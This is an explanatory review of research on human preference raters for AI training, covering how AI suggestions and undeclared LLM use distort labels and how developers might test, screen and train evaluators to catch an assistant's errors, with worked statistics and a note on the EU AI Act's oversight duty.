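They tested this with two small language models, three training methods and both datasets. Each trained model got three benchmark scores, all based on how often its answers beat those of a GPT-4 model. Compared with training on simple votes, 32 of the 36 scores rose and four fell. The median change was a gain of 1.6 points, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant.

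All eight gains of more than four points came from one training method, SimPO, which had worked very badly on HelpSteer2. With simple votes, SimPO cut one model's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 36.9% to 6.1%. With the reliability estimates, the model scored 26.1%, still below its original score, so the largest gains on HelpSteer2 came from limiting the damage SimPO did.

The researchers also removed each part in turn. These results are for Llama-3-8B, trained on MultiPref with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model:

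| Labels | Weights | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple vote | Equal | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Simple vote | By agreement | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated | Equal | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Estimated | By agreement | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from changing the labels, and weighting did little without that change. The biggest difference in the new labels was the number of ties, which rose from 12% to 29% of the pairs in MultiPref. The method therefore seems to help largely by discarding close comparisons. Dropping the judgements that annotators themselves marked as unsure or as guesses helped less, raising the Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.2%.

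A language model judges both benchmarks. If some annotators had copied their labels from a similar model, giving those annotators more influence could have raised the scores without making the labels any closer to what people prefer.

### Generous and strict raters

Some disagreement comes only from how people use a rating scale. Two people may like an answer equally, but one gives it 90 out of 100 and the other gives it 70. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting two numbers for each rater:

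predicted rating = slope × reward model's score + offset

A generous rater has a high offset, and a rater who uses only the middle of the scale has a low slope. To limit noise, the method pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters, as Yu and colleagues did with their radiologists. The share of a rater's own estimate that survives is:

τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance between raters and V is the variance that noise adds to this rater's estimate. Suppose that raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 20. Then τ² is 100, and after four ratings V is also 100. If those ratings average 20 points above the overall average, the method treats the rater as 10 points generous. After 16 ratings with the same average, V falls to 25 and the method treats the rater as 16 points generous.

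On PRISM, the public dataset with the question about South Africa's president, this method reduced the typical error in predicting a person's rating by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. On PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful content is, the reduction was 9.66%. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error on PRISM by 7.46%, so most of the gain there came from adjusting for how generous or strict each rater was. The method slightly hurt predictions when a rater had given around three ratings and began to help at five. Predictions improved for 71.9% of raters and got worse for the rest.

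The correction raises or lowers all of a rater's predicted ratings together, so it can't change which of two answers scores higher unless the slope is negative. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without it. Raj did raise accuracy on pairs by relabeling the training data with the corrected scores and training new models, one of which gained 8.8 points and another 12.9.

On MultiPref, the correction reduced the error by only 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted about 18%. The formula assumes continuous ratings, while MultiPref records which answer people preferred and by roughly how much. The method is therefore of little use for the preference data that most reward models learn from. It also does not measure skill, since a strict rater may be as accurate as a generous one.

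### How AI suggestions change the labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens to a dataset when annotators see a model's suggestions. The 410 annotators, from Prolific, made more than 7,000 annotations. They read quotes from community discussions, such as people in New York explaining their decisions about COVID-19 vaccines, and marked the themes that applied, rather than rating preferences. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

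Some annotators worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text or already highlighted on the screen. The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of annotators applied was 40% without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. The share that all five annotators applied rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. When people worked alone, "basing decisions on data" was one of the rarest themes, occurring four times in 200 quotes. With text suggestions from GPT-4, it occurred 19 times.

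Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the labels from people working alone and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

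These themes are open to interpretation, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. GPT-4 may have identified themes that people missed. But a developer can't use the assisted labels to evaluate GPT-4, because the labels partly reflect its suggestions. The same problem would arise if raters saw an assistant's verdicts and a developer then used the raters' choices to test a reward model that tends to favor the same responses as the assistant.

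Annotators had little reason to notice the suggestions' influence. On the New York quotes, those who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they weren't faster. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI didn't notably change how helpful they found them.

#### Help that nobody declares

Schroeder and colleagues knew which annotators had help, but a company that hires crowdworkers may not. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers about undeclared use of language models. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for written answers, 44 had seen it. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that newer researchers may be missing it. In an earlier study the paper cites, 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a language model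 to answer open-ended questions.

The 44 researchers most often noticed a writing style typical of AI or an unusually fast answer. Forty-one had expected the problem, and 31 of them had taken precautions such as warnings or attention checks. Five of the other ten were unsure what to do.

Writing style is the most useful clue that a rater used AI, but preference data doesn't capture it when raters only choose between A and B. Speed can still be measured, but a fast rater may be careless rather than using AI.

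### Assistance under written rules

Some developers openly allow AI help and set rules for it. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 trained annotators checked preference pairs over about nine months. They could use search engines and leading models from several companies. They had to look up factual claims and have a model run any code. They were not allowed to rely entirely on a model, and they remained responsible for the final choice.

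The team compared three annotation procedures by training a reward model on the data from each. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Data from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this average by 0.4 points. Adding notes written by language models, including a guideline for judging each pair, raised it by 1.1 points. The full procedure, with search and AI tools, raised it by 3.2 points.

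The same annotators worked on three different but similar sets of pairs, and models trained on those sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 points could therefore be noise, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to be. Annotators got the tools and the rules together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also covers only the team as a whole, so it doesn't show which annotators used the tools well.

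Annotators all followed the same rules but could choose among many models for assistance. Using different models may make their errors less alike, although Kohli's AI judges made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Other parts of the procedure make annotators more likely to adopt the models' opinions. For questions with a right answer, a language model often judged each response correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. Of the kinds of help Jain and colleagues' raters received, a verdict with reasoning misled them most. Some annotations took only ten seconds, which leaves little time to check anything.

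The team also measured how often other methods matched its verified labels. On questions with a right answer, people without AI tools matched 81% of the labels, models alone matched 75%, and models guided by people matched 87%. But annotators had used AI tools to produce the verified labels, so this comparison favours methods that use AI.

### When most raters lean on the same assistant

If most annotators defer to the same assistant, the labels the program infers will be close to the assistant's answers, so an annotator who catches the assistant's errors will seem to be making errors.

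The next table shows this for an assistant that is right on 80% of items. As before, a is an annotator's accuracy when the assistant is right, and r is their accuracy when it is wrong. The consensus score is the accuracy that a program would assign the annotator if it took the assistant's answers as correct.

| Annotator | a | r | True accuracy | Consensus score | Score beyond the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
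| Defers | 0.97 | 0.10 | 79.6% | 95.6% | 0.01 |
| Checks | 0.88 | 0.60 | 82.4% | 78.4% | 0.07 |
| Ignores the assistant | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70.0% | 62.0% | 0.06 |
| Is always right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 80.0% | 0.15 |

The annotator who defers to the assistant gets the highest consensus score, well above the annotator who never makes a mistake. A developer who weighted votes by these scores would give the assistant's errors even more influence.

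Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested how well such methods work when annotators copy answers. They replaced some of MultiPref's annotators with simulated cheaters, who either copied GPT-4 on every question, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. At most 20% of the pool copied GPT-4.

Each method's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen real annotator above a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Dawid–Skene method averaged 0.68. In the worst tenth of trials it scored 0.41 or less, meaning it tended to rank the cheaters higher. It worked well when few cheaters used GPT-4 and got worse as their share grew.

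This result applies directly to the reliability scores for MultiPref, because they come from the same method and dataset. It shows that the scores would be a poor way to find out whether an annotator had copied a model, though it doesn't show that any real annotator did.

#### Scoring what a rater adds

Zhang and colleagues' own method rewards agreement between annotators that copying from a language model can't explain. The developer has a language model answer the same questions as the annotators, then picks two questions to which the model gave the same answer. An annotator gains a point if their answer to the first question matches a colleague's answer to it, and loses a point if it matches the colleague's answer to the second.

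An annotator who copies the model gives the same answer to both questions, so their gains and losses cancel out on average. One who judges independently gets a positive score, because they agree with a careful colleague more often on the same question than across different questions.

The last column of the table gives the expected score when the colleague is the annotator who checks. In this example, the score is proportional to a + r − 1, the difference between how often a person agrees with the assistant when it is right and how often they agree when it is wrong. This difference is close to the definition of skill with AI. The annotator who checks now scores about seven times as high as the one who defers.

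On MultiPref, the method scored 0.85 on average at distinguishing real annotators from cheaters, and its 10th-percentile score across trials was 0.77. Having the model's answers to half of the questions was usually enough for the developer to do better than the same kind of scoring without any model answers.

It has several limits:

- If most colleagues defer, there is little independent judgement to agree with. In the example, every score shrinks about sevenfold when the colleague is someone who defers, so the developer would need far more data.
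- The developer has to guess which model people are copying. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying several and keeping each annotator's lowest score.
- If the model is much better than people, the agreement that remains between people may consist of shared mistakes, and the method would reward them.
- The simulated cheaters followed simple rules. The method's guarantees are weaker against people who form an opinion and then blend it with the model's answer.

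#### Test items and repeated questions

Test items with known answers can reveal deference to an AI assistant without relying on consensus, but only if the assistant gets some of them wrong. Schroeder and colleagues included questions to check that annotators understood the task. Annotators failed 11.6% of these checks, and AI help did not significantly change that rate, though it changed their other labels a great deal. The checks were easy cases on which almost everyone had agreed in advance, so they could identify annotators who were confused about the task but not those who deferred to the AI.

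A better test would mix items that the assistant gets right with items that it gets wrong. If the assistant were wrong on every item, a person could do well by rejecting everything. Choosing the items also saves work, because an annotator would have to do hundreds of ordinary items to see enough of the assistant's errors. The developer must get the correct answers from a source that doesn't share the assistant's mistakes, and questions of taste may have no correct answer.

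Ghafouri and colleagues propose judging annotators by whether they agree with themselves. A developer can repeat a question in a later session, reword it, or swap the order of the answers. An annotator who disagrees with everyone else can still pass this test. In their analysis, removing the least consistent annotators moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, so the choice of test can affect the results. But someone who always copies the same assistant may also be very consistent, so consistency can show that a person isn't answering at random, but not whether the judgement is their own.

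### What the datasets record

All of these methods depend on what a dataset records. MultiPref records annotator IDs, whether each annotator is classed as an expert, and each person's stated confidence. PRISM records IDs and demographic details. HelpSteer2 lacks IDs, as do many open preference datasets, according to the July 2026 study. None of these fields shows whether a person had AI help with a particular label. Schroeder and colleagues released their labels for both the assisted and unassisted conditions, but those labels describe themes in quotes, not preferences between AI outputs.

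To measure annotators' skill with AI, a preference dataset would need to record, for at least some items, the annotator's first answer, what the assistant showed them, their final answer, and a reliable correct answer. If no public preference dataset has these, outside researchers can't calculate uplift, a or r for the people whose choices train reward models. They also can't distinguish careful annotators from annotators who all copy one good assistant, since both groups would show high agreement. Any claim about these annotators' skill with AI would then have to rest on experiments with other people doing similar work.

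## Trials of selecting and training evaluators

Developers can rarely tell from preference datasets who uses an assistant well, so to get such evaluators they have to test candidates directly or train the raters they already have. The evidence on both approaches is indirect, because the best-documented screening of debate judges selected people for agreeing with each other and the subject taught in a large recent training trial was fractions.

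### How one experiment screened its judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges through Pareto, an annotation company that had already vetted them for general reasoning. In the first week, the judges answered 24 practice questions and saw the right answer after each. In the second week, they answered 24 harder questions without seeing the answers. The researchers then dropped the quarter of judges who agreed least with the others, and anyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality. Twenty-one people, or 70%, passed.

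Khan and colleagues ignored accuracy when ranking the judges, because debate is intended for questions whose answers nobody knows. When they checked afterwards, ranking the judges by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement. This is partly because, when a question has two possible answers and the majority is usually right, agreeing with the majority is nearly the same as being right.

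The experiment's design also made agreement between judges a better guide than usual. Each consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer, so two judges who believed whatever they read would have disagreed about half the time. An ordinary assistant gives everyone the same answer, so judges who copied it would agree with each other and pass this screen.

Twenty-four questions is also a short test. A judge who is right 70% of the time will match or beat one who is right 80% of the time in about a quarter of such tests, so some of the rejected judges were probably as good as some who stayed.

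Because the judges were screened, the results are limited evidence about ordinary overseers. The 88% accuracy in debate describes people who passed two rounds of vetting and had a week of training. If the nine rejected judges would have scored 70%, all 30 together would have averaged about 83%. In an unscreened group, debate's ten-point lead over consultancy would be larger if the rejected judges were mainly people who trusted dishonest consultants, and smaller if they were mainly people who couldn't follow two opposing arguments. Researchers could test this by letting some rejected candidates take part and reporting their results separately.

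### Why self-assessment is a poor screen

A questionnaire would be much cheaper than two weeks of paid judging. Data from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) show how well one might work. In the study, 246 people used GPT-4o to help them solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, then estimated their own scores and completed a 31-item questionnaire about their knowledge of AI.

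Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65, and an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.45. The table shows how the three parts of the questionnaire correlated with the results.

| Self-rated AI literacy | Actual score | Overestimate of own score | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical understanding | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
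| Critical appraisal | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Practical application | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

People who rated their AI literacy highly were more confident, but they did not score significantly higher. Those who claimed more technical understanding also overestimated themselves more, though the effect is small. If a developer hired the half who rated their technical understanding highest, those hires would overestimate their scores by roughly 1.3 problems more than the other half would.

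AI literacy didn't predict how well people could tell which of their answers were right, either. The chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a wrong one averaged 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The questionnaire may have failed partly because there was little variation in scores to predict. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. Judging by the earlier sample, about six people in a group this size would have scored above 16 without AI, so GPT-4o's errors may have misled even the strongest reasoners.

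Asking candidates how they use AI could be misleading too. The 53 participants who said they used GPT-4o only to check their own answers averaged 10.5, while the 145 who said they relied on it heavily averaged 13.0. The published group averages don't quite reproduce the overall average, so the exact gap is uncertain. Copying GPT-4o was a good strategy on this test, so a high score is little evidence of whether someone would catch its mistakes.

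Participants in a second experiment could earn a small bonus for accurately estimating their own scores. The 245 participants with AI still overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems, and the 207 without AI by 3.9.

Confidence is a doubtful criterion for another reason. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. In another experiment, with 249 participants, people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. A developer who hired the most confident candidates might therefore select for under-reliance on AI.

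Judging their own ability accurately seems to help people use AI, as Caplin and colleagues found. But a developer can measure that accuracy only by testing people and comparing their scores with their own estimates. Information about people's backgrounds can't replace the test, since experience and familiarity with AI did not predict which radiologists benefited from it.

### A test with planted errors

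The most direct test is a sample of the work itself, with an assistant that is sometimes wrong. A developer could run it like this:

1. Collect items like those the evaluator will judge, with correct answers from a source that doesn't share the assistant's mistakes.
2. Save the assistant's real advice on each item, including its errors. If there are too few errors, plant more and check that a competent person could catch them.
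3. Mix good and bad advice in random order, without telling candidates how much of it is bad.
4. Measure accuracy separately on the items where the advice is right (a) and where it is wrong (r).
5. Test the people who pass on fresh items, and use only the new scores to estimate how good they are.

Khan and colleagues took a precaution similar to the one in step 3 by not giving each judge an equal number of honest and dishonest consultants. With equal numbers, a judge who had agreed with the first few consultants would have had reason to distrust the next.

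#### How many planted errors?

Suppose a developer wants to hire people who catch at least half of the assistant's errors. One candidate would catch 60% in the long run and another 40%. With n planted errors, the standard error of a measured catch rate is:

√(r(1 − r) / n)

With 25 planted errors, this is about ten percentage points for either candidate, which is as far as their true rates are from the 50% cut-off. The table shows how often one of these candidates would fall on the wrong side of the cut-off by chance.

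| Planted errors | Chance of misclassifying the candidate | Test length if half the advice is wrong | Ordinary items needed if the assistant is right 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 25% | 22 | 55 |
| 25 | 15% | 50 | 125 |
| 41 | 10% | 82 | 205 |
| 67 | 5% | 134 | 335 |
| 101 | 2% | 202 | 505 |

About 67 planted errors are enough to classify each candidate correctly 95% of the time. Each candidate would need to face about 97 for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two. Dong and colleagues' experts each faced only 26.

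A test with 67 errors and 67 pieces of good advice is practical only for short tasks. If each item took 20 minutes, as in Recchia and colleagues' second study, a candidate would need about 45 hours. At the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid, testing each candidate would cost nearly $1,600.

The developer can save time by stopping the test as soon as the result is clear. For example, a candidate could pass once they have eight more catches than misses, and fail once they have eight more misses than catches. This rule misclassifies each of our two candidates about 4% of the time and takes an average of 37 planted errors. Someone who catches exactly half would need about 64 on average, but whether that person passes or fails matters least.

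#### Why the items must be fresh

Regression to the mean makes the best candidates look better than they are. Suppose that candidates catch 50% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of ten points in their true ability, and each takes a test containing 40 planted errors. The top-scoring tenth will catch about 72% of the errors on that test, but about 64% on a new one. They are still much better than average, but a developer who reported the 72% figure would exaggerate both their skill and the benefit of selection.

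#### Choosing between catches and false alarms

A developer also has to decide how to trade a against r. Suppose Ana has a = 0.95 and r = 0.40, while Ben has a = 0.85 and r = 0.60. On 1,000 items with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, they would make these mistakes:

| Evaluator | Rejects good advice | Misses the assistant's errors | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 45 | 60 | 89.5% |
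| Ben | 135 | 40 | 82.5% |

Ben catches 20 more errors but rejects 90 more pieces of good advice. He is the better choice only if missing an error does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That may be the case for a safety check on a medical model but not for routine style ratings.

This test would measure skill with AI more directly than the screens that researchers have used, but it is still a proposal, because Dong and colleagues planted errors to study experts, not to hire them. A developer would need to follow the people who passed and a random sample of those who failed to see whether the test predicts how many real errors they catch. As in Dong and colleagues' study, the planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones.

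### Training with the right answers

Training could improve the raters a developer already has. Jain and colleagues' raters became more accurate between rounds, but perhaps because weaker raters left. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports tentative evidence that people use AI better when they get feedback on the right answers. The table shows the difference in performance, in standard deviations, between people using AI and the better of the person or the AI alone.

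| Condition | Results | Average difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Only the harm associated with explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. Across all the studies, the evidence that feedback matters is weak, with the data 2.4 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it doesn't. The evidence is stronger among results with explanations, where the data are 21 times as likely if feedback makes a difference.

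Feedback may not have caused these differences. None of the 74 studies in the reanalysis randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and only ten gave any. If those ten used tasks where the AI's errors were easy to spot, people would have done well without feedback. The researchers tried to account for other features of the studies in 12 further analyses. The direction of the results stayed the same, but unrecorded differences between the studies could still explain them.

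The typical study also gave people little chance to learn, with 30 trials and no practice.

In three studies with trial-by-trial data, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had useful information about it. This raises accuracy, but it may only train evaluators to defer to the AI. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, someone who practises on 30 items will typically see it succeed 27 times and fail three times, and so will mostly learn to trust it. Teaching people to catch errors would require practice items with many more errors than the assistant normally makes.

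Training evaluators with feedback requires known answers, which the hardest oversight work doesn't have. Khan and colleagues' training offers a partial solution, since their judges practised on easier questions with known answers before harder ones. However, all 30 judges had this training, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

The form of the feedback matters too. Khan and colleagues also gave judges a score intended to reward them for stating their confidence honestly, but many judges thought the best strategy was to always be as confident as possible. The researchers replaced the score with a calibration game that everyone played for an hour or two.

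A proper trial of training doesn't need to be large, because averaging over a group cancels much of the luck in individual scores. Suppose trained raters catch 60% of planted errors on average and untrained raters 50%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points in true ability within each group. If each rater faces 20 planted errors, which is far too few to judge any one rater, about 36 raters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

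### Feedback on how people use AI

A developer can also tell people how they have been using an assistant, which requires no answer key. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 people from Prolific. Participants practised on ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, most groups had an assistant that gave hints by default and a full answer only on request.

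After each problem, some participants saw a short note written by a language model. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice on the next problem. Maier and colleagues call this metacognitive feedback, which is feedback that helps people monitor their own thinking. Other participants earned points with no cash value, and received fewer for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

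| Group | Practice problems where people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback reduced requests for full answers by about five percentage points and raised test scores by about the same amount, or a third of a question. Both effects were significant in the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned, but would have narrowly missed significance in two-sided tests. A simpler analysis gave stronger evidence for the drop in requests (p = 0.006). The points had no significant effect on either outcome.

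The feedback seems to have changed what people did without making them measurably better judges of their own ability. Before the test, participants predicted how many questions they would get right, and all five groups underestimated their scores by similar amounts. Their confidence in individual answers also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in every group. This second comparison is weak because it had to leave out 303 people who got all six questions right or all six wrong.

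The trial provides little evidence about catching an AI's errors, because the assistant was designed to be correct and nobody had to reject bad advice. It is still relevant to oversight because raters who keep up their unassisted skill have some basis for disagreeing with an assistant, and notes like these might help them do so.

The results also qualify the case against self-assessment. Participants who were more confident beforehand that they could solve fractions without AI did better on the test and asked for fewer full answers. General trust in AI predicted neither. People may know roughly how good they are at a familiar school task but have little idea how well they would catch a chatbot's mistakes.

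### What selection can cost

Selecting raters with a skill test can change whose values the group represents. Suppose a pool has 800 people from a majority group and 200 from a minority. If 70% of the majority pass but only 35% of the minority do, perhaps because the test is in the minority's second language, the minority's share falls from 20% of the pool to 11% of those who pass.

Now suppose that 45% of the majority group and 85% of the minority group find a type of joke unacceptable. In the full pool, 53% object, but only 49.4% of those who pass do, so the majority verdict reverses even though nobody has changed their mind.

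The developer could restore the original balance by giving each minority rater who passed about twice the weight of each majority rater. But this works only if the minority raters who passed hold the same views as those who failed. It is safer to use selected raters for questions that have right answers and a separate, representative sample for questions of values. Khan and colleagues' screen would be particularly unsuitable for choosing the representative sample, because it removes the people who disagree most with everyone else.

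Selection can also narrow the range of faults that red-teamers find. Suppose that only two people in a pool of 50 would discover a particular fault, and that their ability to find it is unrelated to their scores on the selection test. If the developer keeps the ten highest scorers, the chance of keeping at least one of the two is only 36%. A test built from known kinds of error can't select people for their ability to find unknown kinds, so a developer has good reason to keep some red-teamers who didn't score well.

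A test becomes outdated when the assistant changes. Someone who is good at spotting one model's contradictions may miss the subtler errors of its successor. In the earlier example, the top tenth caught 14 percentage points more errors than average on fresh items. If people's ability to catch the old assistant's errors correlates at 0.5 with their ability to catch the new one's, and ability varies as much as before, that advantage shrinks to seven points.

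Continuous testing would help. If one item in 50 contains a planted error, a rater who judges 500 items a week will see ten planted errors a week. After seven weeks, the rater will have seen 70, enough for the developer to tell a rater who catches 60% of them from one who catches 40%, with about 95% accuracy. The developer would have to remove the planted items before using the ratings as training data, and replace them often enough that raters don't learn to recognise them.

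### A legal duty to use competent overseers

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. High-risk systems include many used for hiring and credit scoring. The duty covers people who oversee these systems in use, but generally not raters whose choices train a chatbot.

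The article sets no test or minimum score for competence. An organisation could rely on job titles or a training certificate, although neither shows whether an overseer catches the system's mistakes. Separate scores for how overseers handle the system's good and bad advice would be much better evidence. The requirement that overseers have authority also matters, because an overseer who spots an error but can't overrule the system can't prevent the harm.

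When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations should therefore check the version of the Act now in force for the date that applies to their system.
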